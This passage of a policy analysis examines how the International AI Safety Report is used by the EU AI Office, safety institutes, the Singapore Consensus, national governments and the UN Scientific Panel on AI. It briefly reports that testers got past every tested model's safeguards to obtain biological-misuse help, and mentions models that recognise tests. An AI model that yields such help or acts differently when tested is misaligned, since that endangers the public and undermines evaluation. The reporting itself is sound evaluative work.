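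The Code's writers did not think the Office was keeping up with the science well enough. In a statement published with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI and work out what it meant for the Office. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit, an AI safety unit of 100 people, and regular updates to the chapter, for example every two years. Bengio signed the statement six months after publishing the 2025 Report. He evidently did not think the Report could do this job for the Office. The Report can describe the frontier once a year, but the Office still has to decide which companies to question about it.

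## How do safety institutes, national governments and the UN use the Report?

Outside the EU, the clearest evidence of the Report's use is in a research agenda from a conference that Singapore's government held in April 2025 and in the UN Scientific Panel's first report, from July 2026. Both cite the Report by name, alongside many other sources. Australia's government summarises it on official web pages, and experts advising California cited it in 2025. All of them used it as background, which is roughly what the governments at Bletchley Park asked for.

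### What an institute's own tests can add

The UK AI Security Institute has the closest ties to the Report. It coordinated the interim edition, according to the institute's website, and still supplies most of the secretariat. It also tests models, and in December 2025 it published about two years of results as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort varied widely. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later.

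The Report's writers run no experiments, so they could not have made that comparison themselves. The 2026 Report contains the general finding that harmful outputs have become harder to obtain but users still sometimes get them. The institute's test gives a regulator some idea of how much harder, at least for those two models and that team of testers.

Tests provide much less evidence about the world outside the laboratory. They cannot measure whether firms are hiring fewer junior staff because of AI, or how many criminals try to attack a model's safeguards. A synthesis can cover such questions with surveys, employment data and incident reports. It can also show where studies disagree, as the 2026 Report does for biological uplift, while an institute mostly publishes its own results.

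The Report's general findings and safety institutes' specific tests can complement each other. In the Report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI performs worse in languages with little online text. Singapore's safety institute, Singapore AISI, describes a more specific test in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries checked AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. The applications behaved inconsistently, and their protections were inadequate across languages. The institute has also worked with South Korea's to test whether AI agents can carry out routine tasks without leaking data. A banking regulator in the region could learn from the Report that AI is weaker in some languages, and from these tests that leaks of customer data are one problem to check for.

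The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The US member had already dropped "Safety" from its name and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name suits its joint exercises, in which members work out how to test the same systems consistently. The Report is probably most useful to this work for explaining why tests give misleading results, and is much less helpful on the practical details of running them.

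### The Singapore Consensus

The Report describes gaps in the evidence but does not tell anyone which to fill first. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research. The Singapore Conference on AI describes the meeting as building on the Report. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out the result, and they use the Report in several specific ways:

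- They take their definition of general-purpose AI from it, and this sets the scope of the agenda.
- They credit it as the inspiration for their "defence-in-depth" structure, which divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.
- They link their chapter on risk assessment to the corresponding chapter of the 2025 Report.
- They draw their proposals from it and about a dozen other research agendas, including ones from the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

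This use is more substantial than a passing citation, but it also carried over some weaknesses. The Consensus uses the 2025 Report's definition of an AI system, which Roel Dobbe had criticised for leaving out people. Song and colleagues also describe the Report as "backed by 33 governments", a number that seems to count the EU, the OECD and the UN as governments.

The Consensus goes further than the Report by proposing research. The Report explains that outsiders often lack the access they need to check a developer's claims. The Consensus proposes research on secure testing facilities, where an auditor could examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal it. It also looks for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rival companies would gain from sharing. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, and the contributors think AI developers could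 do the same with risk thresholds. The agenda leaves out policy research.

Staff from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes contributed to the Consensus, as did someone from the EU AI Office. They took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't show that the institutes adopted the agenda. Singapore AISI lists the Consensus among its resources and calls it a living document. Nobody from the US centre is on the list of contributors, although the agenda draws on a document from NIST, the agency that houses the centre.

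A second conference followed in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is described in its text as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. It makes societal resilience a fourth area of research, which the 2025 version had treated as part of control. The 2026 Report had given resilience its own chapter five months earlier, but the contributors attribute the change to the growing number of incidents, which had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They may well have reached the same view as the Report's writers from the same events.

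The new version also comes closer to giving practical advice. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge that the science on sexual images of children and other abuse is fairly mature, and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. A government that accepted this would spend less on basic research and do more to get companies to use existing tools. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The Hugging Face attack, which became public in the month the Consensus came out, made both principles seem less theoretical.

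It is hard to tell whether the Consensus has changed what anyone funds, because governments and companies had other reasons to pay for this research. Some of the same people also worked on both the Consensus and the Report. Bengio helped plan both conferences, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann coordinated the writing of both versions after working on the Report, and Stephen Clare contributed to the second version while leading the Report's writing. The Consensus is therefore good evidence that the Report is useful to its own community, but weaker evidence that the Report has persuaded anyone outside it.

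### National and state governments

Australia has made modest use of the Report. Its industry department summarises a few findings on a page about the 2026 Report, and a similar page covers the 2025 edition. On the 2026 page, the department correctly notes that the Report makes no policy recommendations. It then adds its own sensible conclusion that the uncertainty about AI's progress to 2030 highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. The page doesn't connect the Report to any Australian law or spending decision.

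The ministers' forewords to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition show how differently governments can read the same text. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, presents a shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust, encourage adoption and bring growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw of India connects safety with inclusion and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. He also mentions concentration of power as one of the edition's subjects, although the edition no longer has a section on market concentration. Neither minister commits his government to act on any finding.

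The AI Impact Summit in India held a session on the new edition with digital ministers. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, the speakers discussed how to turn scientific evidence into practical tools and regulations. Bengio and Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, called for shared standards and international agreements. Although Bengio chairs the Report, he was expressing his own views rather than its findings. The participants made no decisions at the session.

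California offers a more promising case. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened experts who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They cited the 2025 Report and divided risks into the same three categories. They also recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Three months later, the legislature included versions of all three recommendations in SB 53.

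Some of the Report's evidence may have reached the law this way. The group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also worked on the Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, later reviewed the 2026 edition. But the Report makes no recommendations, so the group's recommendations cannot have come from it. The group also used many other sources, including the history of tobacco and energy regulation, and California might have passed much the same law without the Report.

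Documents can show that the Report changed a decision only if a government recorded that it changed its plans because of a finding, and officials seldom write this down. Some uses also leave no trace, such as when a civil servant checks a claim in the Report before briefing a minister. The documents therefore probably understate how much governments use the Report, and they don't provide a good way to estimate by how much.

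### How the UN Scientific Panel came about

The UN now has its own body for assessing AI. The General Assembly adopted the body's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The body has 40 experts, who serve a three-year term. They must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs. Like the Report, their work should inform policy without prescribing it.

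More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly no longer had a consensus when it considered the list in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the project a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the US in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel itself but objected to the Russian member's ties to state institutions.

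Members serve in a personal capacity, so two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, could join despite their government's vote. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

| | The Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
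| Source of its mandate | A British commission that other governments agreed to support | A General Assembly resolution |
| Scope | General-purpose AI, and since 2026 only emerging risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Who writes | Over 30 researchers under the Chair | 40 members, at most two from any one country |
| Who settles the text | The Chair | The members, by broad consensus |
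| Role of governments | Their nominees comment on drafts | They can nominate candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members |
| Frequency | Two full editions about a year apart, with two Key Updates in between | One report a year, plus briefs |
| References in the latest report | 1,451 | 386 |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff |
| Future | No permanent home yet | The General Assembly may review it in 2027 |

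The UN Panel has the stronger political mandate, because almost every country had a say in creating it, but the Report has had a much more thorough outside review. The Panel's members wrote their first report within about three months of their first meeting, in more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. They describe it as preliminary and as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts.

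Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the resolution left the UN Panel to set its own procedures. In the climate and biodiversity bodies, member governments set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The UK had published such rules for the Report in 2024.

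### Does the UN's first report cite the Report?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its findings cover seven domains:

1. AI science and where it is heading
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy
4. Security, systems and the environment
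5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

Three of the 386 references are to the International AI Safety Report. Two are entries for the 2026 Report, and the third is for the First Key Update. The UN members cite the 2026 Report for the claim that new training methods and more computing power at the time of use are driving progress, and for the claim that, without independent assessment, confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill. They cite the Key Update for the statement that advanced models could help private actors obtain biological and other weapons.

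These citations support important points, so they are better evidence of use than a courtesy mention in an introduction. But they are a very small part of the reference list, and the UN members could have cited the original studies for each claim instead.

The UN members also use the phrase "evidence dilemma", which they define as policymakers needing evidence to act when, by the time it exists, it may be too late. They leave out the other danger in the Report's definition, that of acting early and getting it wrong, so it may not be clear from their version why this is a dilemma.

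### The case that they complement each other

Bengio and colleagues intended the narrower 2026 Report to complement the UN Panel's work. The UN's FAQ calls the Panel's position "distinct and complementary" but does not mention the Report.

The UN Scientific Panel's first report supports this view fairly well. It discusses all six subjects that no longer have their own sections in the 2026 Report, though it covers copyright only briefly. It gives most attention to the divide between countries. For example, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States and 15% was in China. A UN trade body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were not engaged in major discussions about governing AI.

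The UN members also assess benefits, which the International AI Safety Report mostly doesn't cover. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics could already treat the people it identified. A health ministry can learn more from this example than from a list of risks, since it shows what has to be in place before the technology is worth buying.

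The International AI Safety Report covers malicious uses of chemical and biological technology, which the UN Panel largely cannot. The General Assembly restricted the Panel to non-military matters, and the Panel's members take this to exclude such uses as far as they concern the military domain. They mention biological threats only briefly. A government that wants to know whether AI helps people build chemical or biological weapons needs the Report's much longer section, along with newer test results.

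The UN report is also more recent, and partly fills the gap left by the lack of a new Key Update for the first half of 2026. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert questions, had risen from about 26% in the First Key Update to 45%. In April 2026, developers of the Firefox web browser fixed 423 security bugs with the help of advanced AI models, compared with a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

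This breadth leaves less room for detail, however. The UN members cover seven domains in fewer than 50 pages before the references, often in short bullet points. The text also shows signs of haste. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, counted from 1940 and explicitly for the United States. The 2025 Report is still more detailed on bias and privacy.

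### The case that they duplicate or compete

Much of the UN report covers the same topics as the International AI Safety Report, including the latest test scores, models that recognise tests, cyberattacks, jobs and loss of control. The UN Panel's first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), published in September, also addresses loss of control, which is central to the Report's narrower scope. The brief defines the term more broadly than the Report does, requiring only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Two bodies that Bengio chairs or co-chairs therefore now define the same term differently, and a diplomat and a regulator could easily misunderstand each other when using it.

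Overlap between the two reports can be useful when their interpretations of the evidence differ. The UN Scientific Panel contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the International AI Safety Report notes that studies in the United States also found no effect on overall employment, so the contrast may partly reflect which workers the researchers studied. An official who read only the UN report could miss this and might put too much faith in copying Danish institutions.

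The UN says its Panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses, and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". This understates the continuity of the Report, which has come out in some form every year since 2024. The UN's point about permanence is stronger, because the Report still depends heavily on British staff and on one person's willingness to chair it. Oweke argues that no equivalent institution could replace the UN Panel if it failed to gain authority. That seems right about the Panel's breadth and membership, since the Report has neither the remit nor the worldwide mandate to take over all of the Panel's work.

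The more practical worry is that the two reports will compete for people's time and attention. The UN Panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The next AI summit is in Geneva the following month, so a third edition of the Report could appear within weeks of the Panel's. Bengio would have to work on both, and some of the same specialists would probably be asked to read drafts of both. Large governments can cope with two assessments, but a small ministry with one or two people working on AI may read only the summaries, or only one of the documents.

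Pouget and colleagues wanted the broad UN assessment to come out only every few years, but there are now two annual reports. Having both would be easier to defend if the UN Panel published its full assessment less often and used short briefs for urgent events, but the resolution requires a report every year.

### What a shared chair changes

Having Bengio in both roles makes coordination easier. He knows what each team is working on, so he can keep them from duplicating work and pass evidence between them before it is published. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were Senior Advisers to the 2026 Report, also sit on the UN Panel. According to Mila, several members of its community contributed to the UN report as well.

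The drawback is that agreement between the two counts for less. Bengio also helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and belongs to the UN Secretary-General's separate Scientific Advisory Board, according to Digital Watch. Because one scientist with strong and well-known views took part in all of these, an official who finds the same warning about loss of control in each can't be sure that several groups reached it independently, though some may have. It is safer to trace the warning back to the original experiments and see who ran them.

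Bengio has less control over the UN text than over the Report. The UN Scientific Panel has a co-chair, Ressa, and 38 other members, and it describes its findings as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. But Ressa may not offer a contrasting view of the risks. At the July launch, Bengio said, according to Xinhua, that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa warned that humanity would fail to realise AI's potential gains on its present path.

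Critics also question the UN Panel's independence from the industry. According to Oweke, four of its 40 members have their primary jobs at large American technology companies. None of the 2026 Report's writers works for an AI developer, although developers review the drafts. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close ties between the UN Panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation comes from one outlet's investigation, and such ties would not show that anyone changed a finding. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest on an ongoing basis, so governments could reasonably ask the UN to publish the declarations.

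The arrangement may not last. The General Assembly can reconsider the UN Panel's terms of reference during its 2027 review of digital cooperation, and Bengio's term on the Panel ends in February 2029.
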